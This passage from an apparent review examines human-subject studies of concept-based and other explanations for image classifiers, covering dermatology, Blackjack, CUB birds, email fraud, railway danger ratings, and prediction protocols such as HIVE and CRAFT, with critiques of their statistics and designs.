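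The model classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only 70% of the ten used in the study. The doctors using it were right 78.3% of the time, though the study had no unaided group for comparison. They got 88.3% of the melanomas right but only 68.3% of the keratoses. They may have leaned towards diagnosing melanoma because missing a cancer is much worse than checking a harmless growth. A crowdworker who had never treated a patient might not weigh the two mistakes this way.

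The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who ranged from Blackjack novices to skilled players. Each played 15 games, the first without AI. In the other 14, a CBM read the cards, identified concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. Furby and colleagues divided the players into eight groups that differed in which model they used and whether they saw concepts, sliders and saliency maps.

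One model suggested the right move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. The paper's results section gives these accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but its description of the models shows that those figures are for the concepts. The mix-up matters most for the weaker model, because players agreed with it on 74.6% of moves, which is about 7 points below its real accuracy rather than the 22 implied by the results section.

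Unlike the doctors, some players saw the model's suggestion without concepts. Concepts raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test for the two models together). Sliders had no significant effect on accuracy.

The most striking contrast between the studies concerns agreement with the model. When doctors intervened on a concept, they agreed with the model less often than when they didn't, whereas Blackjack players agreed with it more often. It's tempting to conclude that experts use interventions to challenge an AI and lay people use them to talk themselves into following it. The numbers depend heavily on what counts as agreement:

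| | Intervened | Did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, any of the model's answers | 78.1% | 81.8% |
| Doctors, the model's first answer | 65.6% | 81.8% |
| Players, any of the model's answers | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| Players, the model's first answer | 76.7% | 77.1% |

The main measure counts a match with any answer the model gave, including answers it gave after a participant moved a slider. People who intervene can get several answers from the model, so they have more chances to match one. When only the model's first answers are counted, the difference disappears for the players and grows for the doctors.

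The doctors' figures also rest on few images. Furby and colleagues report 93 interventions, averaging 2.91 per image where any took place, so the doctors intervened on 32 of the 120 images they judged. The 78.1% is therefore 25 out of 32, and one more agreement would have raised it to 81.3%, almost the same as for the other images. Two doctors made nearly 60 of the 93 interventions, so the figures depend heavily on their habits.

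More importantly, people chose when to intervene. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is wrong has a good reason to move the sliders. In that case, the disagreement caused the intervention. Furby and colleagues report a significant difference among the doctors (p = 0.03) and conclude that not intervening led to more agreement. The test can't establish that, because nobody assigned the doctors to intervene on some images and not others.

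The studies also differed in several ways besides expertise. The doctors' model got about three in ten images wrong, while half the players had a model that was almost always right. All the doctors had sliders, but half the players didn't, and the 77.1% includes moves by players without them. The doctors needed training to judge whether a blurry patch was a plaque, while the players needed only addition to check the total of a hand of cards. The lay players may therefore have been better able to check the concepts than the doctors were.

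Furby and colleagues suggest that the doctors treated the model as a second opinion, while players followed it when they were unsure. This is plausible and fits what happened with Morrison's birders. To test it, researchers would have to show the same skin images and model to doctors and lay people, and randomly decide who could use the sliders.

They also point out that when doctors intervened, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy. They take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but doctors could agree at that rate and still accept many of the model's mistakes. A doctor who agreed with the model on seven images out of ten, including all three it got wrong, would have rejected three correct answers and diagnosed only four patients correctly.

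The study compares clinicians by experience only in their opinions of the explanations. Those who strongly agreed that they could diagnose skin disease from images gave an average rating of 0.71 out of 1, while those who merely agreed gave 0.64. The questionnaire's usual average is 0.68. The comparison covers a dozen doctors grouped by their own estimate of their skill, so it is at most a hint that more experienced clinicians find concepts easier to use. The ratings don't measure whether the concepts improved their diagnoses more.

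### When the user weighs the concepts differently

In the simulated tests by Koh and colleagues, correcting a CBM's concepts made its answers much more accurate. When the doctors intervened, they generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of their 93 interventions changed its answer.

Part of the reason may be that the doctors were often exploring. Furby and colleagues classed 48 interventions as corrections, in which a doctor adjusted a concept once, setting it close to fully present or fully absent. The other 45 were smaller or repeated adjustments, which doctors could have made just to see how the model reacted, so there is no reason to expect them to improve its accuracy.

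But a model can also give a concept much less weight than a doctor would. Here is an invented example. Suppose a model adds up its concepts and calls a lesion malignant if the total is above 2. It gives "dark colour" a weight of 1.5 and "ulcer" a weight of 0.3. A doctor notices that the model has missed an ulcer and switches it on. The total rises from 1.5 to 1.8, and the answer is still "benign". To the doctor, the ulcer might have settled the matter. (The skin model in the study used a small neural network for this step, so the effect of one concept could also depend on the others.)

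A crowdworker who doesn't know how much an ulcer matters would have little reason to object to the weight the model gives it. A doctor who disagrees with that weight has to decide whether to believe the model or herself, and the explanation may well make her trust the model less. That is good if the model's weights are poor, but if the model has found a real pattern that doctors overlook, her prior beliefs could lead her to reject a correct answer. One Merlin user hoped explanations would point out features that "people did not really think of before", which will only happen if users are open to explanations they don't expect.

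Disagreement of this kind isn't limited to professionals. Furby and colleagues note that some Blackjack players may have had strategies that differed from the guide that supplied the model's correct moves. A study of novices in an unfamiliar domain mostly avoids such conflicts, which makes its results easier to interpret but leaves out disagreements that experts will face every day.

### Adjusting a result for a different mix of people

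If a study includes people at several levels of expertise, its results can sometimes be adjusted to fit a group with a different mix. The formula is a weighted average:

effect in the target group = sum over expertise levels of (effect at that level × that level's share of the target group)

The table shows an invented study of a concept explanation for skin images. The effect is the change in accuracy compared with seeing only the AI's answer.

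| Level | Effect (points) | Share of study | Share of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | +12 | 60% | 0% |
| Trainee dermatologists | +6 | 30% | 40% |
| Consultants | −1 | 10% | 60% |

In the study overall, the explanation adds 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 points. In the clinic, it would add only 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 points. The effect at each level is the same in both calculations, but the study's figure is higher because most of its participants were students.

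The same calculation works with the real results from Morrison and colleagues, who measured the effect of the AI's answer and the explanation together. With the sentences, experts gained 8.7 points and non-experts 39.6. The average gain would be about 12 points in a birding club with 90% experts and about 37 among users of a beginners' app with 10% experts. These estimates assume that the members of each group resemble the study's participants and have the same AI, kinds of photographs and task.

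If the invented study had included no consultants, the effect in the clinic would be 2.4 + 0.6e, where e is the unknown effect on consultants. The clinic would lose 0.6 points if e were −5 and gain 8.4 if e were +10. The study's data wouldn't show which is closer to the truth, and recruiting another thousand students wouldn't help. We could assume that consultants respond like trainees, but then the answer for 60% of the clinic would come from that assumption.

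Researchers can narrow the range of possible effects a little by measuring how often consultants are right without the explanation. If consultants are already right 90% of the time with only the AI's answer, the explanation can add at most 10 percentage points. The possible harm has no equally useful limit, since a bad explanation could in principle lead them to change many correct answers. A study of crowdworkers alone is even less informative, because nobody in the clinic has the only level of expertise it measured. Researchers also couldn't use Furby's Blackjack players as the lowest level in a study of dermatologists, because the players were doing a different task.

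The formula can be used with only a few consultants, but its estimate may be imprecise. Consultants make up 10% of the invented study and 60% of the clinic, so an error of 10 points in their estimated effect would shift the clinic's result by 6 points.

Levels of expertise also have to mean the same thing in a study as in real use. Morrison and colleagues' program divided experts from non-experts according to participants' scores, so a different sample might have divided them differently. Furby and colleagues relied on doctors' ratings of themselves, but self-ratings showed no sign of matching performance in the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues. A short test with published questions would be easier to reuse in a clinic. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data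 analysis separately, which would let researchers distinguish a consultant who has never used an AI system from one who helps to build them.

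## Bird species, card games and other test domains

Much of the evidence about concept explanations comes from people looking at photographs of birds, largely because the data already exist. To train and test a CBM, researchers need images with a label for every concept, and collecting those labels is slow and expensive. The bird dataset CUB already has 11,788 photographs with labels for 312 attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard visual benchmark for CBMs, so using it also lets researchers compare a new method with older ones.

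Most people also find bird species hard to tell apart, which can be an advantage. When Kim and colleagues designed HIVE, they worried that participants would ignore the explanations and answer from their own knowledge, as anyone could when telling a dog from a cat. So they tested every method on bird species, and hid the species names to stop participants from choosing a name they recognised. This makes comparisons between explanation methods fairer, because participants have little else to go on. But participants also lack the kind of knowledge that a doctor would use to check an explanation.

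Sometimes birds replace the domain that motivated the research. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, so their method learns which facts to mention to each listener. They tested it on chest x-rays, but the "doctor" and the "patient" were neural networks, one set to prefer medical terms and the other everyday words.

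Teneggi and colleagues gave 40 people lists of bird features, without photographs, and asked which of five species each list described. They had chosen species that their simulated listeners identified particularly well. The tailored lists improved people's accuracy, which is decent evidence that people can use a well-chosen list of features, but not that a patient would understand an explanation of an x-ray.

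Games give researchers even more control. In the Blackjack study by Furby and colleagues, the concepts followed from the cards, and a strategy guide supplied the right move. Bogani and colleagues object that people don't typically build CBMs for Blackjack. They also discuss a 2023 study in which Das, Chernova and Kim tested concept explanations in two game-like tasks. Participants played alone, then with explanations, then alone again, and the researchers measured how much their solo play improved. This shows what people learned from the explanations, whereas a doctor would normally use the system while deciding.

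Bird identification is more clear-cut than medicine or safety work. Anyone can point to a white throat, but a clinician may notice that a patient looks unwell without being able to say why. Each bird also belongs to one species, so researchers can mark every answer right or wrong. Judgments of danger are harder to mark. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) cites earlier research in which expert train drivers differed widely over whether and why a scene was dangerous.

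Misidentifying a sparrow also harms nobody. Participants get only a photograph, while a birdwatcher in a field would have the bird's song, the habitat and the time of year as well.

### Labels for species instead of photographs

CUB is popular, but its labels are not very reliable. A single crowdworker, not a birder, labelled each photograph, and workers described the same thing differently. One might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, the researchers labelled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, leaving 112 of the original 312.

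Researchers who test CBMs generally use this processed version. It removes a lot of noise, but its labels describe the species rather than the photograph. For example, a Savannah sparrow photographed from behind still has the label "striped breast".

Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels matched the workers' original labels on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to only 84% when they kept just the labels workers were sure of, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute but the species label marked it as absent. This can happen when only the males of a species have a certain colour.

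These figures imply that species labels add an attribute the worker didn't see in about 6% of all pairs, and omit one the worker did see in about 12%. Some workers also made mistakes, such as labelling a bird's body and tail when only its head was in the picture.

A model trained on species labels can score well by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this with a model that had to predict each concept from a small patch of the image. When they trained it on species labels, it relied on a patch near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It was mostly using the head, which is a good guide to the species. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

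This could mislead someone who checks the explanation as intended. A participant who sees "striped chest" looks at the sparrow's chest and finds stripes, but the model may have inferred them from the head. The explanation then describes the sparrow correctly without showing what the model relied on. Bogani and colleagues used a different kind of model, so we don't know how often theirs made such inferences. But they trained its concept detectors on species labels too, using the other 198 species in the dataset.

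The researchers made sure that participants could check the boxes. After the team picked 20 clear photographs, two researchers labelled the six concepts in each by hand. They agreed 90% of the time and settled the rest by discussion, so the test was cleaner than the dataset.

The new wording caused a different problem by changing what some concepts meant. CUB's "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. But the crown is just the top of the head, and it can be brown on a bird with no crest. A label for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, became one for the colour of the eyebrow. Participants were therefore checking for features that the model hadn't learned to detect. Lay people may not have noticed, but a birder might well have seen that the system kept getting crests wrong.

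### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the same experiment in two domains. After exclusions, 363 people judged emails and 342 judged sparrows. Each person judged ten items, five from each class. The model classified eight of the ten correctly, so its accuracy was 80% for everyone who saw its answers. In normal testing, it had classified 92.3% of emails and 81.4% of sparrows correctly.

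The researchers expected people to know emails well but to find the concepts vague. Three concepts pointed to fraud ("problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction") and three to a legitimate email ("update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request"). When two of the researchers labelled these concepts independently, they agreed only 74% of the time. The sparrows, by contrast, were an unfamiliar subject with concepts that people could see.

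The email task was also less familiar than it sounds. Bogani and colleagues removed the sender's address and replaced the names of people and companies with placeholders, because a suspicious address can give a fraud away and participants who spotted it could have ignored the concepts. They say they weren't trying to simulate a realistic email task. This was reasonable for testing concepts, but at home many people would look at the sender's address first.

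The table shows how accurate each group was. The odds ratio compares a group's odds of answering correctly with those of the no-support group, after adjusting for differences between participants and between items.

| Group | Emails: accuracy | Emails: odds ratio | Birds: accuracy | Birds: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Label only | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
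| Answer with concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer with editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

With emails, all three groups with AI support were significantly more accurate than the group without it. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without AI support (p = 0.016 for fixed concepts and 0.005 for editable ones). Neither concept group did significantly better overall than the label-only group in either domain.

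The estimated benefit of the AI's answer alone was almost the same for emails and birds, with odds ratios of 1.44 and 1.42. It was statistically significant only for emails because the bird estimate was less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.11, compared with 1.11 to 1.89 for emails. The other odds ratios are also fairly similar across the two domains, so the choice of domain may have mattered less than the significance tests suggest.

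Concepts had one significant advantage over the label alone. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Concept explanations are meant to help people catch the AI's mistakes in this way. With birds, the significant gains were all relative to having no support, and all came from photographs that the model had classified correctly.

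Participants who saw concepts also read instructions that defined each feature and linked it to a class, such as a striped chest to the Savannah sparrow. In the bird study, small pictures showed them where on the bird to look. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but the other two groups got no list of features. Some of the concept groups' advantage over unaided people could therefore have come from the instructions rather than the AI. That part of the advantage might not carry over to experts, who already know what distinguishes the classes. A future study could give every group the list and vary only what the AI shows.

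### A hard task, clear concepts and active use

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users edit them. Each condition is plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

The two tasks were about equally difficult, judging by how well people did without help (76% and 73%), but participants felt surer about the emails. They gave the highest possible confidence rating to 25% of their email answers and only 12% of their bird answers. The best evidence that concepts helped people catch mistakes came from the email task, even though people who feel unsure have more reason to consult an explanation.

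People corrected concepts more accurately when the concepts were clear. In the bird study, people who could edit concepts changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. People could evidently tell more easily whether a bird's chest had stripes than whether an email had an operational tone.

The claim about active use depends on which participants we count. In the bird study, 30 of the 86 people with editable concepts never changed one, and in the email study 31 of 87 never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded those 30 people from the bird study, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. It was significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% only after this exclusion (p = 0.049).

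The exclusion is a problem because it removed the least active people from only one group. People who never touch the boxes may also look less carefully at the birds, and the label-only group presumably included less careful people too. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement in the email study.

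However, their supplementary tables show some improvement there as well. Compared with label-only support, the odds ratio for editable concepts rose by roughly a fifth with emails (from about 1.15 to 1.41) and a third with birds (from about 1.39 to 1.89). The email result still wasn't significant, but it moved in the direction expected from self-selection.

A fairer test of editing is to compare everyone who could edit the concepts with everyone who saw fixed ones, since people were assigned to these groups at random. In the bird study, the two groups were right 83% and 82% of the time, respectively. The group averages imply that, among those who could edit, the 30 people who never did were right about 77% of the time and the other 56 about 86%. If editing made no difference, a fixed-concept group with the same mix of people would average about 83%, very close to the actual 82%. So it's quite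 possible that being able to edit added nothing, and that the people who edited would have done well anyway.

One finding suggests that editing helped. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, and the difference remained among people who edited at least once. But people chose which birds to edit. The instructions asked them to correct the boxes even when they agreed with the AI's answer, so some may have recognised the bird first and corrected the boxes afterwards. Researchers could test whether editing helps by letting each participant edit the boxes for only a random half of the birds.

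Even without self-selection, two studies can't show which condition caused a difference in the results, because the emails and sparrows differed in familiarity, in how clear the concepts were and in whether people had to read or look.

To separate the effect of the concepts' clarity from that of participants' familiarity with the species, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could show everyone the same sparrows and give half of them vaguer concepts, such as the predominant colour of the body, which Bogani and colleagues had left out as too subjective. Or they could keep the concepts the same and teach half of the participants the two species beforehand.

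### Railway danger without railway staff

Two studies from Dresden University of Technology used railway safety, a domain in which mistakes can kill, but did not recruit people who work in it. For the 2025 study, Müller recruited 33 people aged 20 to 68 from the university's participant pool. For each of 60 still images of people near railway tracks, they read an AI's verdict ("dangerous" or "not dangerous") and said whether they agreed. They then saw five snippets from other images, which supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

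Müller wrote the verdicts and chose the snippets by hand, without using an AI, to control exactly how well they matched the image. The explanations contained no words, so participants had to work out what the five snippets had in common.

The table gives the average rating for each kind of explanation, with an example of what participants saw when the image showed someone walking on the tracks.

| What the five snippets had in common with the image | Example | Average rating |
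|---|---|---|
| Place and action | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Place, with varied actions | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Place, with the same wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Action, with varied places | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated the varied actions lower than the exact match and no better than an action that was wrong every time. Müller had expected people to like the varied actions as much as the exact match, because they suggest that the AI has learned the general point that being on the tracks is dangerous whatever someone is doing there. Participants cared much more about whether people were on the tracks than about what they were doing.

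Train drivers might react differently from the participants. Müller cites research showing that drivers habitually study people's actions and body language to try to infer their state of mind, whereas the participants mentioned mental states in only 0.4% of their explanations. A driver may therefore see an important difference between someone crossing the tracks and someone standing on them, and object more strongly to an AI that confused the two. The finding about location seems more likely to hold for drivers, since a person on the tracks is in the way of a train regardless of who is judging.

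The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the verdict. When the AI called a scene dangerous and gave a closely matching explanation, people who agreed rated it 90.8 on average and people who disagreed rated it 40.7. Müller analysed the results by agreement rather than correctness because people had different ideas of what was dangerous, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a study of sparrows.

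In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked whether people notice when an AI relies on something irrelevant. Each of 59 people from the university's pool rated a simulated AI 128 times. This time, each explanation consisted of five whole scenes. If all five showed a person at the same distance from the tracks as in the original image, this implied that the AI had used distance. Varying distances implied that it had ignored it. The scenes could also match or vary in the direction the person faced, the person's action and the background.

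Participants gave higher ratings when the scenes matched in distance (60.1, against 48.5 when it varied), direction (58.4 against 50.2) and action (57.4 against 51.2), which are all sensible things for the AI to use. It should not use the background, because an AI that recognises danger that way may fail at another station. Yet participants rated the AI about the same whether the background matched or varied (55.0 and 53.6). Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones. The instructions had warned them that scenes could be too similar, and that an AI which depended on such similarity might not cope with new images.

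Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered an easier question than whether the AI should be using the background. They may have asked whether the background mattered to the danger, decided that it didn't, and ignored it. This would be a serious weakness in anyone responsible for approving such a system. But an AI specialist would know that models often rely on backgrounds, and might check for that straight away.

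Train drivers could also differ from the participants because they use their surroundings to anticipate problems. The background affects the danger on a working line, but it did not at the railway testing site where all the photographs were taken. A driver who gave the AI credit for matching backgrounds might therefore have a good reason that a novice lacks.

Müller and Klausing name the use of novices, still images and a simulated AI as limits of their study. The use of novices would be fairly easy to address, because Müller has published the images, instructions and data from the 2025 study. Another team could show the same 60 scenes to train drivers and compare their ratings with those of the original participants. The main difficulty would be finding drivers with enough time, since the session took up to two and a half hours.

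## Tasks that stand in for real decisions

Participants in the railway studies rated an AI, while those in the sparrow study identified the bird themselves. Researchers use both kinds of task to test whether explanations work, but an explanation that does well on one may do badly on the other. The table lists the common tasks.

| Task | What participants see | What they do | What counts as success |
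|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The input, often with an explanation | Predict the model's output | Matching the model, even when it is wrong |
| Counterfactual simulation | The input, the model's output and an explanation | Name a change to the input that would change the output | The output really changes |
| Verification | The input, the model's answer and an explanation | Accept or reject the answer | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones |
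| Choosing among explanations | Explanations for several possible answers | Pick the most convincing one | It belongs to the right answer |
| Rating | An explanation, often with the model's answer | Say how clear, useful or trustworthy it is | A high rating |
| Decision | The input, the model's answer and an explanation | Give their own answer | Being right |

Both kinds of simulation appear in the 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, and researchers still use them. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for instance, treats them as tests of whether people accurately understand how a model makes decisions.

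A task can be artificial for one user and realistic for another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know which changes to the application would alter the AI's recommendation. Counterfactual simulation is close to this applicant's real task. An engineer who must find out how a model will behave before its release also has good reason to practise predicting its output. Predicting the output is more artificial for a dermatologist, who needs the right diagnosis even when the model's is wrong.

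The same answers can score differently on forward simulation and on naming birds. In the sparrow study, the model classified eight of the ten birds correctly, and there were only two species to choose from. Someone who gave the model's answer every time would score 100% on forward simulation and 80% on naming birds. An expert who named every bird correctly would score 100% on naming birds, but only 80% if the researchers marked those answers as predictions of the model's output. The two scores differ only because of the birds the model gets wrong, which are the cases where its user most needs to notice a problem.

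Forward simulation is a particularly weak test of a CBM if participants can see the concepts, because the model's answer depends only on those concepts. People could learn from a few examples that a blue "striped chest" box usually means a Savannah sparrow, and then predict the model's answers without looking at the birds. They would have to look at the chest to notice that the model had wrongly detected stripes.

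### Learning to predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by removing the explanations before the test. Participants first study five images, each with the model's answer and an explanation. They then predict the model's answers for seven new images shown without explanations. They do this three times, and during the tests they can look back at the examples they studied, so they don't have to rely on memory.

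The researchers built the protocol for heatmaps, and compared six heatmap methods with a group that had no explanations. A control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each image, made without using the model, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder. Each method gets a score called Utility:

Utility = average accuracy with explanations ÷ average accuracy without explanations

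In one scenario, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted the model's answers 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had trained without explanations. The unrounded figures give a Utility of 1.34.

That scenario used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers chose images so that the model misclassified half of them, which meant knowing about dogs didn't help. Another scenario used leaves from two plant families that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The last used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused.

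Three of the six heatmap methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps fail when the two classes look alike in the highlighted places. A heatmap can show that the model used a fox's ears, but not whether it used their shape or their width. If they are right, a concept explanation might help where heatmaps did not.

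In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tried this with the same protocol, which Fel had helped to design. Their method cuts images into crops and looks for recurring patterns in the network's response to them. It presents each concept as a set of crops and a heatmap showing where the concept appears in the current image. The concepts have no written labels, such as "pointed ears", so participants have to work out what the crops have in common. The team also tested ACE, an older method that groups similar pieces of images into concepts.

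In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later adapted the protocol for 465 Prolific participants. Their method blurs part of an image, checks whether a feature inside the network switches off, and draws a box around the part responsible. They replaced the leaves with otters and beavers because the leaf images were no longer available. The table shows both teams' Utility scores.

| Study and method | Husky or wolf | Leaves, or otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
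|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues: ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Fel and colleagues: CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Geng and colleagues: ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Geng and colleagues: CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Geng and colleagues: VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

No concept method helped with the foxes in either study. This is evidence against the idea that heatmaps failed on the foxes only because they don't show what the model detected, although crops without names may not have shown that clearly either.

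CRAFT's score for the huskies fell from 1.53, the best result in one study, to 0.89, the worst in Geng and colleagues' study. They recruited from a different platform, used adapted sets of images, gave people more training examples in the later rounds and replaced CRAFT's heatmaps with boxes. Any of these changes might explain the drop. In each study, the team's own method had the highest score for the huskies, so a comparison by researchers who hadn't invented any of the methods would help.

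The comparison behind CRAFT's high score also has a weakness. Fel and colleagues report exactly the same results for the heatmap and no-explanation groups as Colin and colleagues did, so they evidently compared new participants with people from the earlier study. Colin and colleagues recommend this as a cheap way to add methods, but it gives up random assignment, and the quality of participants on Mechanical Turk can change over time. Geng and colleagues tested new participants in every group.

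Utility scores from different scenarios aren't comparable, because the maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. In the otter task, people without explanations already predicted the model's answers 89% of the time, so perfect accuracy would have given a Utility of only 1.12. VisionLogic scored 1.10, close to that maximum, but was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16). The fox task also became much easier. Average accuracy without explanations rose from 60% in the original version to 86% in the later one.

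### What better prediction shows

A gain on this protocol shows that the explanations helped people learn to predict the model's answers to new images. That would be useful to someone checking the husky model before release, because a person who can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf has found a serious fault.

The test doesn't show that people would make better decisions with the model's help, because participants never see the model's answer and so never decide whether to accept it. The test also doesn't measure any benefit of having the explanation at hand. A dermatologist might forget everything she learned about the model last week and still find it useful to see "plaque" next to the photograph she is examining.

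Predicting a model's output also isn't quite the same as understanding the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people on Prolific to predict how a simulated AI would label wavy curves. The AI labelled each curve by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. Similar bumps elsewhere made the right stretch hard to find without the heatmap. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels for 20 more, with the heatmaps still visible.

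Of the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the AI's rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the shape of a curve isn't easy to describe. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without learning how the AI worked.

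Asking people whether they understood was even less informative. Participants whose heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by only 70% or 55% did little better than guessing, at 54% and 53%. Yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had fully correct heatmaps.

Baer and colleagues argue that explanations must at least help people predict an AI in a simple experiment, because otherwise they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This seems reasonable for someone who has to supervise a model, but it is less convincing for concept explanations. A label such as "striped chest" could remind a birdwatcher to look at the chest and so help her name the bird, even if she doesn't know how the model weighs stripes against other concepts.

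### Accepting and choosing answers in HIVE

In their HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge the AI's answers instead of predicting them. Each of the 19 studies had 50 participants and tested one explanation method on one task. In the agreement task, participants saw an answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the right answer.

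The methods included two kinds of heatmap, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two kinds of prototype explanation, from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The table gives the results for birds. Its last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answer picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
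| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet was the best of the four at helping people separate right answers from wrong ones in the agreement task, but people still accepted 53.6% of the wrong answers, along with 73.2% of the right ones. If an AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted its answers at these rates, they would accept a right answer in 58.6% of all cases (0.8 × 73.2) and a wrong one in 10.7% (0.2 × 53.6). About 85% of the answers they accepted would be right, only slightly more than the 80% if they had accepted everything.

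The ranking of the methods depended on the task. People shown Grad-CAM explanations accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones, but Grad-CAM scored best when people could compare four explanations side by side.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong answers to confirmation bias, meaning that people tended to believe an answer once they had seen an explanation for it. They may be right, but no group saw answers without explanations, and participants might have accepted most answers anyway, on the reasonable assumption that an AI is usually right. The researchers left out such a group because they had hidden the species names, so an answer without its explanation would have been meaningless to participants.

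People in the heatmap studies also had to identify which of the four answers the model had chosen. When the model was wrong about a bird, people using Grad-CAM identified its choice 53.6% of the time but picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is direct evidence that people using the same explanations can often predict a model's answer without being able to recognize and correct its mistakes.

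### What participants saw of the prototypes

Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations greatly. ProtoPNet had learned 2,000 prototypes for the birds, and its explanation of a single answer included ten of them, with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, the team removed most of the numbers and showed mainly the matching parts of the photographs. Participants also rated how similar the parts in each pair looked.

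ProtoTree classifies a photograph with a decision tree, checking at each step whether the photograph contains a certain prototype. The full tree had 511 checks, with up to ten on the path to an answer, which pilot participants found overwhelming. In the distinction task, participants therefore saw the model's path up to the last two checks and made those themselves to arrive at one of four species.

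Colin and colleagues consider this kind of simplification unfair, because an explanation's complexity is part of what an evaluation should measure. If ProtoPNet does well only after researchers remove most of its output, a hospital that installs the original version may get worse results than the study reported. But a sensible developer would also simplify the display before giving it to doctors. The HIVE results are best read as results for the simplified versions.

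In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) also criticised HIVE's questions. They argued that ratings on a fine scale are unreliable when nobody has agreed what each point means. They also objected that Kim and colleagues had hidden the strength of each match and marked the matches with rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the model responded to the background.

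In the paper's own experiments on Mechanical Turk, participants mostly chose between pairs of images. To test whether they could follow a model's decision, they were shown the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a confidence level and a number representing its class, and asked to guess the model's answer. They guessed ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96% of the time.

This is far higher than the 54.5% in HIVE, but the task was much easier. Participants had to predict the model's answer, not find the right one, and could often do so by looking for the number that appeared most. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. In a separate task, people said the matched parts showed the same thing for only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches, so they could evidently predict the model very well even though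 most of the matches made no sense to them.

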